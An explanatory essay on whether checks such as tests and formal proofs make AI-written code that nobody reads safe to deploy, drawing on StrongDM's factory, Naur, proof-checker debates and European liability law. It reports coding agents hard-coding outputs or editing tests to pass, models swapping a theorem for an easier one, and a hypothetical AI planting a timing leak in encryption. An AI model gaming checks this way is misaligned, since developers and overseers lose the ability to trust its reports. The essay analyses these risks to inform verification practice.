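# Does output verifiability make unreadable AI-written code safe to deploy? Arguments on both sides

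## What it means to check code without reading it

Output verifiability means being able to check whether a program does what is asked without knowing how it does it. Programmers rely on it whenever they run tests, but tests have usually supplemented reading the code, catching some of the errors that the programmer and a reviewer had missed. Much new software now comes from coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human direction, and they produce it faster than the people responsible for it can read it. Engineers and researchers disagree over whether it is acceptable to deploy such code based only on checks of what it does, when nobody understands how it works.

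### Unread code and unreadable code

*Unread code* is code that a person could follow but that nobody has read before it goes into use, sometimes only for lack of time. Hiring more reviewers solves that problem. *Unreadable code* is code that a competent person could not follow in any practical amount of time because of its size, form or structure, so hiring more reviewers does little to help.

Code can become unreadable because of its size. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, describes how the AI company Anthropic had a group of agents write a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) in two weeks for under $20,000. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read it once, and might still not know how the parts fit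 together. Much shorter code can also be unreadable because of its form, as with a few pages of raw machine instructions.

The reasons so much code goes unread are fairly well documented. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of coding agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Adoption raised lines of code by 30 per cent and pull requests (proposed changes that await approval before they join the main code) by 23 per cent, but the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent in finished work. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to review, because reviewers took longer, commented more and sent more changes back. At the software company Honeycomb, pull requests roughly doubled in a year while the engineering staff grew by about 40 per cent. In LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026),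 Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at Honeycomb, described a growing backlog and the prospect of code in production that "zero people" understand, not even its author or reviewer.

Estimates of how much code AI writes vary widely. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that Claude, the company's family of AI models, writes 90 per cent of its own code. Both companies sell AI coding tools and are probably not typical. The analytics firm DX asked developers at more than 500 organisations to estimate how much of the code they had merged was written by AI. Their average estimate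 for the first quarter of 2026 was about 30 per cent, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at 30%*.

Google also says that human developers review its AI-written code, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. It is less clear how thorough such reviews are. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 82 per cent said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. Yet 58 per cent said that they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11 per cent said that they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. The survey's sponsor sells AI review tools and stands to gain if human review appears to be failing.

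Public projects keep records of code review, so researchers need not rely on what developers say about their own habits. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. Only about 16 per cent had a human reviewer. But in the sampled projects that also received pull requests from people, humans took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the agents' requests and about 31 per cent of the human ones. A quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2 per cent of those on other people's work.

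The rate may also be changing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 towards 14 per cent, the usual rate for human work, by early 2026. But for 40.1 per cent of agent-written requests, the only person who looked was the developer who started the agent. Agents' work gets more scrutiny than people's if that counts as independent review, and less if it doesn't. On this evidence, wholly unread code is common but may not be the main case. People look at and approve a good deal of AI-written code without following it in detail.

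### One small function and its single failure

The absolute value of a number is its distance from zero, so it is 5 for both 5 and −5. A programmer can write the function in one line that returns −*x* if *x* is negative and *x* otherwise. That line has a bug, though most reviewers would approve it on sight. MERCE's *Introduction to Frama-C*, a set of training slides on a toolkit for checking C programs, uses it to explain why mathematical proof is worth the effort.

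The bug comes from the way computers store whole numbers. A common format uses 32 binary digits, which gives 2³² = 4,294,967,296 patterns. Half of them represent negative numbers, and the other half represent zero and the positive numbers, so the range is −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The absolute value of the lowest number should be 2,147,483,648, but no pattern represents that. In the programming language Java, the function returns the lowest number unchanged, so the result is negative. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact* describes this as "surprising, but true". The function is correct for the other 4,294,967,295 inputs.

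Calling this a bug requires a *specification*, a statement in words or in a formal language of what a program must and must not do. "Return the distance from zero" is a specification in words. A formal specification usually has two parts, which *Proof of Programs with Frama-C* (Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles, 2013) presents as a contract. The precondition is what the rest of the program must guarantee before it calls the function, and the postcondition is what must be true when the function finishes. For absolute value, the precondition might allow any 32-bit number, and the postcondition might require that the result is never negative.

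A *test* runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with what is expected. The function passes tests on −5, 0 and 7. *Fuzzing* runs the program on very many generated inputs to look for crashes or other misbehaviour. A fuzzer that draws a million inputs at random from the full range has a chance of about 1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296, or 0.02 per cent, of hitting the bad one. Even then, the Java program doesn't crash, so the fuzzer detects the fault only if it is programmed to treat a negative answer as wrong. An experienced tester would try the lowest and highest values first and find the fault quickly, because they already know where such faults tend to lie.

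*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input the proof covers. An attempted proof for absolute value has one case for each branch of the code. If *x* is zero or more, the function returns *x*, which is not negative, as required. If *x* is negative, the function returns −*x*, which fits in the format only if *x* is at least −2,147,483,647. But this branch guarantees only that *x* is below zero, which allows one value whose negation does not fit, −2,147,483,648. The proof fails at this step, exposing the bug without anyone having to choose that value as a test input by luck.

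Verification tools do this automatically. In CppVerify's tutorial *Your first verified function*, the tool rejects the one-line function when the precondition allows every input, and reports the lowest number as the counterexample. Tools do not always provide a counterexample. A user of the Frama-C mailing list once tried to prove a version of the same function, and the software broke the task into 14 conditions. Four automatic provers confirmed 13 of them and returned "unknown" for the last. The user wanted to know what was wrong with the annotations. An "unknown" could mean that the code is wrong, that the specification is wrong, or that the condition is true but the prover could not prove it, and somebody has to work out which.

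A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. It does not search for proofs, and it applies the same test whether a person, an AI system or an automatic prover found the proof.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors reportedly took him "three years of Sundays". A schoolchild could confirm them in an afternoon by multiplying them by hand, without knowing how Cole found them, trusting him, or understanding any number theory beyond multiplication.

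For many problems, such as sudoku, checking a solution is easier than finding one. A sorting routine may run to thousands of lines of optimized code, but its specification is only that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. Anyone can check a sorted list against this specification without reading the code.

One multiplication is enough to check a factorisation, but a program has to be right on every input it will ever receive, and a correct output for one input doesn't guarantee a correct output for another. A computer can test an absolute-value function on all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

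A formal proof is again easier to check than to find. Finding it may be very hard, and it may be longer than the program, but the checker only has to confirm each step. As the LeadDev article puts it, "You're trusting the checker, not the generator." De Moura writes that the core of such a checker needs a few thousand lines of code, few enough for people to audit completely, and that nothing else has to be trusted, including the AI that wrote the program and the proof.

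People with a backlog of AI-written code could read a short specification instead of 100,000 lines of implementation. They would not need to judge whether the AI was competent or honest. When an agent rewrites the program overnight, the same specification still applies, so they can rerun the tests by morning and require the agent to supply a new proof with the new code. All of this depends on the specification being shorter and clearer than the code. It is for sorting, but hardly for absolute value, where the specification is about as long as the function. It may not be for a payroll system, which has many exceptions and local rules to specify.

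### Three questions that often get merged

Whether a program that "has passed verification" is safe depends on at least three separate questions, though a listener may take the phrase to mean that it is. A function that computes absolute value is enough to show how the questions differ.

CppVerify's tutorial repairs the failed proof by narrowing the precondition so that callers may pass any number except the lowest. The proof then succeeds. For every input the contract allows, the result is not negative, so the code meets its specification.

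A proof cannot reveal that a requirement is missing from the specification, because it compares the code only with what somebody wrote down. The tutorial's postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. A function that returned 0 for every input would satisfy it, and a proof checker would accept the proof. The user on the Frama-C mailing list had written a better postcondition, which also required the result to equal *x* or −*x*, depending on the sign of *x*. Kosmatov and colleagues say that a contract must reflect the informal specification, meaning what people wanted, and that nobody should alter it merely to suit the verification. Whether narrowing the precondition breaks that second rule depends on whether the function can actually receive the lowest number.

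A function can meet its specification and still make the system that uses it unsafe. Documentation in the source code of Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, warns programmers who use absolute value to make random numbers or fingerprints positive that on rare occasions the result will be negative. If a program uses such a fingerprint to choose a slot in a table, a negative result can make it crash or read the wrong data. The function has still met its contract, because a contract guarantees nothing once a caller breaks the precondition. Java's developers added a version of the function that raises an error on the lowest number instead of returning a wrong answer. That is an improvement in an overnight accounting job, but in the controller of a medical pump, a program that halts may do more harm than one that is briefly wrong. Neither the function nor its specification specifies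 which kind of machine it will run in.

People who defend checking often have the first question in mind, and people who distrust it often have the second or third, so both can be right about different questions. They disagree about whether code that nobody understands should be used. Some would allow it if the code passes strong enough checks. Others think checks leave out too much, and that a person must understand the code before other people depend on it. A third group would set the standard by the harm a failure could do, accepting a few tests for a throwaway script but requiring far more for the software in a pump.

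## The case that passing the checks is enough

Some engineers would deploy code that nobody understands if it passes strong enough checks, but they disagree about which checks are strong enough. Some of them accept very heavy testing, while others accept only a formal proof. The two groups make mostly the same arguments, but their positions have some different weaknesses. For example, an agent that games its tests is a serious problem for those who rely on testing but much less of one for those who rely on proof.

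### A software factory with no readers

In July 2025 Justin McCarthy, co-founder of the software company StrongDM, and two colleagues formed a team that would write no code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes their "software factory" and its two rules, that people must not write the code and must not review it. The team was building software that manages who may use which of a company's online services, so a mistake could let the wrong person in.

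The work starts with specifications and *scenarios*. A scenario follows one user's task from beginning to end, such as a new employee getting access to the company's chat service. StrongDM has an interface for curating synthetic scenarios, so people probably don't write every one by hand. Agents then write the program, run it and revise it until the results are good enough.

Ordinary tests were not enough to check the agents' code. Some agents wrote code that returned "true" whatever the input, which is enough to pass a narrow test, and an agent that can edit the tests can also change them to suit its code. The team therefore stores many scenarios outside the codebase. AI researchers similarly hold back part of their data so that they can test a model on examples it wasn't trained on.

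Running thousands of scenarios against the real Slack or Google Drive would break usage limits and cost money, and some failures would be dangerous to provoke on a live service. StrongDM's agents instead built working copies of six such services. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, describes the method in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent the public documentation of a service's interface and had it build a copy. They judged the copy by whether popular software libraries for connecting to the real service also worked with it. This check is a sensible precaution, because an agent that misreads the documentation could put the same mistake into both the program and the copy, and the scenarios would then pass.

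The factory measures success by "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs through all the scenarios that probably satisfy the user. A language model can do the judging. According to McCarthy, the factory uses a rate because much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI agents, which may behave differently from one run to the next, so a single pass is weak evidence that the software works. But the rate doesn't show how serious the failures are. If 9,900 of 10,000 runs were satisfactory, the score would be 99 per cent whether the other 100 runs produced clumsy messages or left a dismissed employee with access to the company's files.

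McCarthy doesn't report how many faults were found in use or compare the code with reviewed code. Willison saw working demonstrations only three months after the team formed, which is impressive, but a demonstration is weak evidence about rare failures. Willison had doubts about the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room for improvement, and Willison estimates that this comes to about $20,000 a month.

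### Martin stops reading

Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to make their code easy to read, announced in July 2026 that he reads none of the code his agents write. In the post, quoted in *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026), he says this is the only way to benefit from their speed. He surrounds the agents with "extreme constraints", including several kinds of test, minimum standards for code quality, and mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to the code to see whether any test fails. He says he has "very high confidence" in the code that passes.

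Other programmers asked who checks the constraints. According to 虎嗅网's *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码？* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, Martin replied that agents write the checking tools too, and that he doesn't read those either. He does check all or a sample of the acceptance tests, depending on how critical the task is. These tests describe in near-ordinary language what the program should do. He also periodically tries the finished program by hand, and he sets strict limits on the length and complexity of functions because he has seen agents get stuck in their own tangled code until he sorted it out.

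That last detail suggests that Martin was defending unread code more than unreadable code. The same goes for Bouchery (2026) in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*. Bouchery relies on the specification and the tests an agent derives from it before writing the program, but still uses coding rules to keep the code readable in case someone has to read it.

On 19 August Martin wrote that he "barely" looked at the code and that controlling the agents was hard work (Goldsmith, 2026, *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*). By mid-September he thought the agents had improved so much that they no longer needed his harness, meaning the constraints around them, or perhaps needed only a very loose one. His post saying so, quoted in *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026), doesn't mention going back to reading the code, but it weakens the original argument. In July Martin trusted the code because it had passed his checks.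 If the agents now need few checks because they have become good programmers, he is trusting the agents themselves, and the checks were supposed to make that unnecessary.

The chip maker Centaur has the best record for testing without review. According to *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, an essay by a former Centaur engineer, the company did not review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. When the engineer left in 2013, about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About 80 per cent of the machines ran new tests, and the rest reran old ones, which took three months to get through once. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, and the engineer guesses that typical software companies ship perhaps a thousand times as many per person.

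This is one engineer's recollection, and few software companies employ a specialist tester for every designer. More basically, Centaur's designers were people who presumably understood what they had designed. Their record is good evidence that a company can do without a second reader, but much weaker evidence about code that no human wrote.

### Why some accept only proof

De Moura, the creator of Lean, thinks passing tests is not enough. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* he argues that tests provide confidence that is hard to quantify, whereas a proof provides a guarantee. He says the compiler Anthropic's agents wrote contains values hard-coded to pass its tests, so it will not work in general. He concedes that better tests would probably catch this, but argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can fit its code to any fixed set of tests. A proof covers every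 input, so it leaves no untested cases to exploit. StrongDM's hidden scenarios address the same problem, though less completely.

Some faults do not show up in a program's output. De Moura imagines an AI rewriting an encryption library so that it takes slightly longer with some secret keys than with others. Every answer is correct and every test passes, but an attacker who times enough operations may be able to work out the key. The specification in his example requires that the running time not depend on the key, so an attempt to prove that the code meets it would fail and expose the fault.

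His most concrete evidence is an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison on zlib, a widely used compression library. With minimal human guidance, Claude rewrote the library in Lean, and the new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing and decompressing any data under 1 GiB returns the original, at every compression level. That theorem would also hold for a program that never made data smaller, or one that used a format no other software could open. The existing tests help rule out such programs, so even this example relies partly on testing.

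Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make it far cheaper to prove that code is correct. By 2009, researchers had verified seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code, but the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Most companies would rather live with bugs than pay for that much work. Kleppmann thinks proof-writing suits language models unusually well, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and if it can, he would take its code over handwritten code "any day".

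When Kleppmann wrote this in December 2025, a specialist still had to guide the process. Part of his prediction has since come true. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The checkers have improved too. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), de Moura told Lorica that Lean users can export a proof and run it through several checkers, two of which are themselves verified.

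*What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (Shafto, Ono and Kominers, 2026) calls for mathematical verification to become a national mission. In a related proposal, *The Infinity Project*, Shafto writes that people currently verify systems case by case, with no general and automatic method. Shafto thinks advances in mathematics could supply one, prevent many data breaches and save billions of dollars a year. Kleppmann doesn't call for a national programme, but he says that users, rather than developers, bear much of the cost of faulty software, so companies might not pay for verification themselves.

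People who rely on testing can reply that a proof needs a precise statement to prove, and much software has none. StrongDM, for example, tries to measure user satisfaction, which nobody has formally defined. But the same product could have a formal rule that no one opens a file without permission, and a proof of that would be worth more than a high satisfaction score. Developers can prove the properties they can state precisely and test the rest, and de Moura himself calls the two methods complementary.

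### The argument they share

Stripped of the details, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. A valid proof holds whoever wrote the code, so nobody needs to trust the author.
2. People already run compiler output that they never read.
3. Reading never caught every fault, and people cannot read as fast as agents write.
4. The effort that goes into reading code would do more good if it went into specifications.
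5. Therefore people may use code that nobody understands, provided that it passes strong enough checks against a specification that people do understand.

The first premise is strongest when the check is a proof. A test result doesn't depend on who wrote the code either, but its value as evidence does, because an author who knows the tests can write code that passes them and does little else.

Few people dispute the third. De Moura's example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of users. Seemann, who at first recoiled from the idea of not reading code, came to think that demanding perfection from AI holds it to a standard human programmers never met. In his view, the new process only has to be better than the old one, as with self-driving cars. He doesn't claim that it is better yet,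 only that nothing inherent prevents it from becoming so.

Although reviewers miss some faults, they may catch others that tests miss, and Seemann notes that some research ranks review among the more effective ways of finding bugs. A team could run every check on Martin's list and also read the code. To justify not reading it, defenders need the fourth premise, that the time is better spent elsewhere.

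This is plausible where the specification is much shorter than the code, but the arguments for it are weaker than they look. Kleppmann says that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand, and de Moura says that it is easier than writing the optimised program. Neither makes the relevant comparison, which is with reading the program. Which is easier must vary from program to program, and a short function with a complicated purpose may well be easier to read than to specify.

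The conclusion leaves open who is responsible for a failure. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) no longer advises reviewing every line, but maintains that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. Seemann imagines a judge who cannot send an AI to prison but can sentence whoever approved the release. A person can accept that responsibility without reading the code, but better checks alone won't settle whether they should.

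### How good is the compiler comparison?

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the second premise. According to Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026), Martin has said that he doesn't review agents' code for the same reason that he doesn't review a compiler's output, although he trusts it only "within limits". Kleppmann draws the same comparison for code that comes with a proof. Scidonia, a company with its own verification tool, predicts in *Code Will Become Opaque* that source code will soon be as opaque to engineers as machine code is now.

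Programmers have good reasons to trust compilers. The source code is exact and people can read it, so when a program misbehaves, they can usually tell whether the source or the compiler is at fault. The compiler applies fixed rules, so they can normally reproduce a fault by compiling the same source again. And millions of people use the same compiler, so when one user reports a fault, the compiler's developers can fix it for everyone.

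A coding agent has none of these advantages when it works from an ordinary request. "Let customers transfer money between accounts" doesn't specify what should happen if the balance is too low, so the agent has to decide. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) lists the unpredictability of language models among the reasons engineers hesitate to trust model-written code. The same request can produce a different program each time. Even if millions of people use the same agent, their experience shows how often it makes mistakes, but not whether it made one in a program nobody has run before.

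StrongDM's release of Attractor, the coding agent central to its factory, illustrates the difference. Willison describes the release as three documents that specify the software in detail, with no code. Users give the documents to their own coding agent, which builds the program. Two users may end up with quite different programs, and if one fixes a bug that her agent introduced, the fix doesn't help the other.

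On this evidence, the comparison is weak for code that has only passed tests. Defenders of proof have a much better reply: a formal specification, which is exact and readable, can take the place of the source. The proof checker applies fixed rules, and everyone who uses it benefits when someone finds a fault in it. The agent can then be unpredictable, because any two programs it writes with valid proofs both meet the specification, even if they have no line in common.

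In a later *Fragments* (2026), Fowler reports an exchange between two programmers. DHH, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the language Rust a good "prompt compilation target" for now, and expected agents to move on to ever lower-level code. Sam Ruby asked what people would then keep, edit and trust as the source of truth. Sam Ruby found that a Rails program of about 60,000 tokens, the chunks of text that language models process, grew to about 4 million when compiled into C. People need something shorter than that to work from, and a formal specification is one candidate.

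However, a specification usually determines less of a program's behavior than its source code does. Scidonia gives the example of a function that transfers money between two accounts. Its contract requires that the amount is not negative and that the sender has enough money. Afterwards, the sender's balance must not be negative and the two balances must add up to the same total as before. A function that ignored the amount and moved the sender's entire balance would satisfy this contract. One could add that the sender's balance must fall by exactly the amount, but then the correct function would break the contract whenever someone transferred money to their own account.

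De Moura's way around this is to use a simple program as the specification. People and an AI write a version that is slow but obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent. This is very close to what a compiler does, because people can read the simple program and it determines the result for every input. Like any specification, though, the simple version helps only if it is easier to follow than the finished program. A proof that both versions give the same results would also miss the fault in de Moura's encryption example, where every answer is correct but the running time reveals the key.

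## The case that someone must understand the code

Some arguments against deploying code that nobody understands are decades older than coding agents. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made one of the best known in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), where he argued that programmers chiefly produce their own understanding of a program, and that its text is secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

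### Programs and the people who know them

Naur's main example is a compiler written by group A, which group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation and written discussions of the design, and group A agreed to review group B's plans. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, even though the documentation discussed at length the facilities group B should have used. Group A's members saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the compiler's original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

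Tests of the compiler's output might not have revealed any of this. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, but only someone who has the theory can tell which ones fit the design. Checking what a program does therefore can't show how hard it will be to change later.

According to Naur, programmers who have the theory know which part of the world each part of the program deals with, why it is written as it is, and how to fit a new demand into it. He thought documents could not convey this knowledge because it depends on recognising similarities between situations, which, like recognising a face, cannot be reduced to rules. He counted specifications among these documents, so better specifications would not have satisfied him.

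Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep producing useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By that definition, a program that agents wrote and nobody read was never alive. Naur also thinks a theory cannot be rebuilt from documentation alone. He advises a new team to throw away the old code and solve the problem afresh, which he expects to take no more work than reviving the old program.

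Defenders of unread code can use that advice, since an agent that can rewrite a program overnight makes it easy to start afresh. But Naur wanted the new team to write the program so that its members would form their own theory of it, which they don't do by having an agent write it. His evidence is thin. Besides the compiler, he cites only a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. Its fault-finders had worked on it for years and could clear up problems that defeated customers' programmers, who had only the documentation and some training. Naur dismissed claims for programming methods partly because nobody had tested them in controlled experiments, but he offered no such test of his own view.

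### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, made a related argument about proof. They began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Its author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This process exposes mistakes, though sometimes slowly. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

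De Millo and colleagues thought that no one would read proofs about programs, because such proofs are too long and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". He can believe it only "blindly, as a pure act of faith", and he still doesn't know how the program will behave outside the limits it was designed for. They feared that such faith would lead people to leave out safeguards. For example, the designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors, on the grounds that verified programs should not have any.

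Two of their objections would apply even if people did read the proofs. Somebody has to translate an informal idea of what people want into a formal specification, and no proof covers that translation. A specification is also a useful check only if it is independent of the program. In practice, when a program fails, people adjust either one to suit the other. An agent that drafts both makes this worse.

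Their predictions have held up poorly. They wrote that for real programs the message would never read "VERIFIED", but people have since verified an operating system core, and Claude has proved properties of many software libraries. They also saw no reason to think a proof would survive a one-line change to the program, but an agent can now write a new proof if the old one fails. Their question about belief is harder to dismiss, because nobody is likely to read those proofs either.

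### A checker small enough to read

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied within months, in *Letter to the Editor* (1979), that a theorem's correctness was not a matter for "a general election". Commenting later on the letter, he credited De Millo and colleagues with some excellent observations, but he thought they had contrasted a reasonable kind of engineering with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

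Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, agreed that people come to believe proofs through a social process, but he thought the process could work on machine-checked proofs too. Instead of reading the proof, a sceptic can read the proof checker, a much shorter program, and satisfy herself that it accepts only valid steps. Other people can read the same checker, or write their own and run the proof through it. The sceptic still has to read the theorem, its assumptions and the definitions it uses to find out what has been proved.

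This works only if the checker is small. Pollack recalls J Moore's remark that the code of an older system, NQTHM, was for a long time longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs. The situation has improved with modern checkers. According to Lean (2026), anyone can submit an independent checker for its proofs to a public site, where disagreements between checkers expose bugs. This resembles the community of critical readers that De Millo and colleagues thought could never form, except that its members examine checkers instead of proofs.

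Human readers also have limits. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) describes Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres, which relied partly on long computer calculations. Three years after Hales submitted it, the referees believed that it was correct but could not check it thoroughly, and Hales started a project to check it by machine. The four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove, now has a machine-checked proof.

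Asperti and colleagues also note that proofs have traditionally served both to certify that a statement is true and to explain why. A checker only certifies. Someone who relies on it learns that a program meets its specification but not why, and Naur would have said that they still lack the theory of the program. They may have no idea what would happen if one of the program's assumptions changed.

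The checker also can't establish whether the theorem is the intended one. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, warns that if the definitions are wrong, "the proofs mean nothing". He wants proofs to be readable partly because a wrong definition can make the steps depart from the reasoning a reader expects. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes language models replacing a statement with one that is easier to prove and sometimes means something else. A checker will accept a valid proof of the replacement. Somebody has to compare the two statements to catch the substitution, but they don't have to read the proof or the code.

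### What a developer can claim to know

In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, Seemann (2026) asked how developers could know that a program works as intended if they neither wrote nor read it. Testing was the best answer he could think of, but he thought that letting language models do the testing left the problem unsolved, because people would then need a reason to trust the tests.

By October Seemann had largely dropped this objection, but he still had a narrower point about tests. A developer whose program passes its tests knows that it gave the expected results in those cases, but not that they are all the cases that matter. The most common mistake is leaving out a test, and she may not realise that it is missing. Reading the code might reveal the gap. On this view reading adds some knowledge, but whether it is worth the time depends on how often readers find what tests miss.

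Seemann now puts more weight on liability. He argued in March that even if unread code fails less often than code that people wrote, some failures will kill people or lose a great deal of money, and the developer will probably take the blame. The company that made the language model will say it never meant people to use it unsupervised, and managers will say they paid the developer to handle the technical side. His example is James Liang, an engineer who went to prison over the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The case shows that an engineer can be punished for what an employer does, but Volkswagen designed its software to cheat emissions tests, which is very different from releasing an unknown fault in good faith.

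Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* applies both arguments to StrongDM's factory, where agents both write and test the code. A human tester is useful because she makes different assumptions from the code's author, whereas an AI model that judges its own code is likely to miss the same things it missed when writing it. On responsibility, the article argues that the law has always assumed that "someone, somewhere, looked at the work". If StrongDM's software let an intruder in, a court might have to decide whether to hold liable the engineers who designed the factory, the company that sold the product or the company that made the model. Customers couldn't easily protect themselves beforehand, because no standard defines what satisfaction score is high enough. Software contracts also still disclaim liability in the same words that vendors used when people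 reviewed the code.

### Who answers for defective software

European law will soon make developers liable for damage caused by defective software, whether or not anyone read the code. A revised directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer who is liable without fault. An injured person must show that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, though national governments have to write it into their own laws. Five days before that date, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

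The rules on evidence may matter most for unreadable code. The European Parliament's summary *Liability for defective products* explains that claimants can ask for relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. If proving a defect is still excessively difficult, a court may let them show only that one is likely. Software that its own maker can't explain seems a good candidate for that rule. If courts agree, selling such software will become riskier, although the rule doesn't require anyone to read code.

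The directive has large gaps. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes but not for money it loses, and that JPMorgan makes the client bear such losses. The directive treats data leaks as a separate matter, so if StrongDM's software exposed a customer's files, the customer would probably have to rely on its contract or on other laws. The Stanford article's question therefore remains unanswered for the product that prompted it.

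The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and in October 2026 members of the European Parliament were split over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to requiring that somebody understand the code. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product have had 24 hours to give warning and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A company can send the warning without knowing how its program works, but it needs a person or agent that can find out quickly. At a talk by the software engineer Bertrand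 Meyer in May, a listener asked whether programs "that no human understands" could ever comply. Meyer's *Questions and answers on AI and verification* (2026) prints the question without an answer.

In the United States, software has largely escaped the liability rules that bind other industries, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. But a 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it acted autonomously. Voss notes that the statute leaves the ordinary rules of fault in place. Under those rules, it could matter whether anybody read the code, because a court may ask what a careful developer would have done.

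A German court reached a similar result when it held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. The case concerned false statements rather than faulty programs, but a company that delegates its programming to AI agents could hardly expect more lenient treatment. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted in *AI and Liability* (Willison, 2026), argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

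### Faults nobody thought to specify

Liability gives a company a reason to look for faults, but its checks can find only violations of the properties that somebody thought to state. A person reading the code may notice a fault that nobody had in mind. *The Quality of Auto-Generated Code* (Loukides and Henney, 2021) gives the example of sorting. One absurd method, permutation sort, tries the items in one order after another until it finds the right one. A list of five items has only 120 possible orders, so the program passes a test on such a list instantly. A list of 20 has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. A proof that the output contains the same items in ascending order would not expose the problem, because the output is correct however long it takes, but a programmer who read the function would see the problem at once.

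The absolute-value function that returns 0 for every input is an even simpler case, because anyone who reads its single line can see it is useless.

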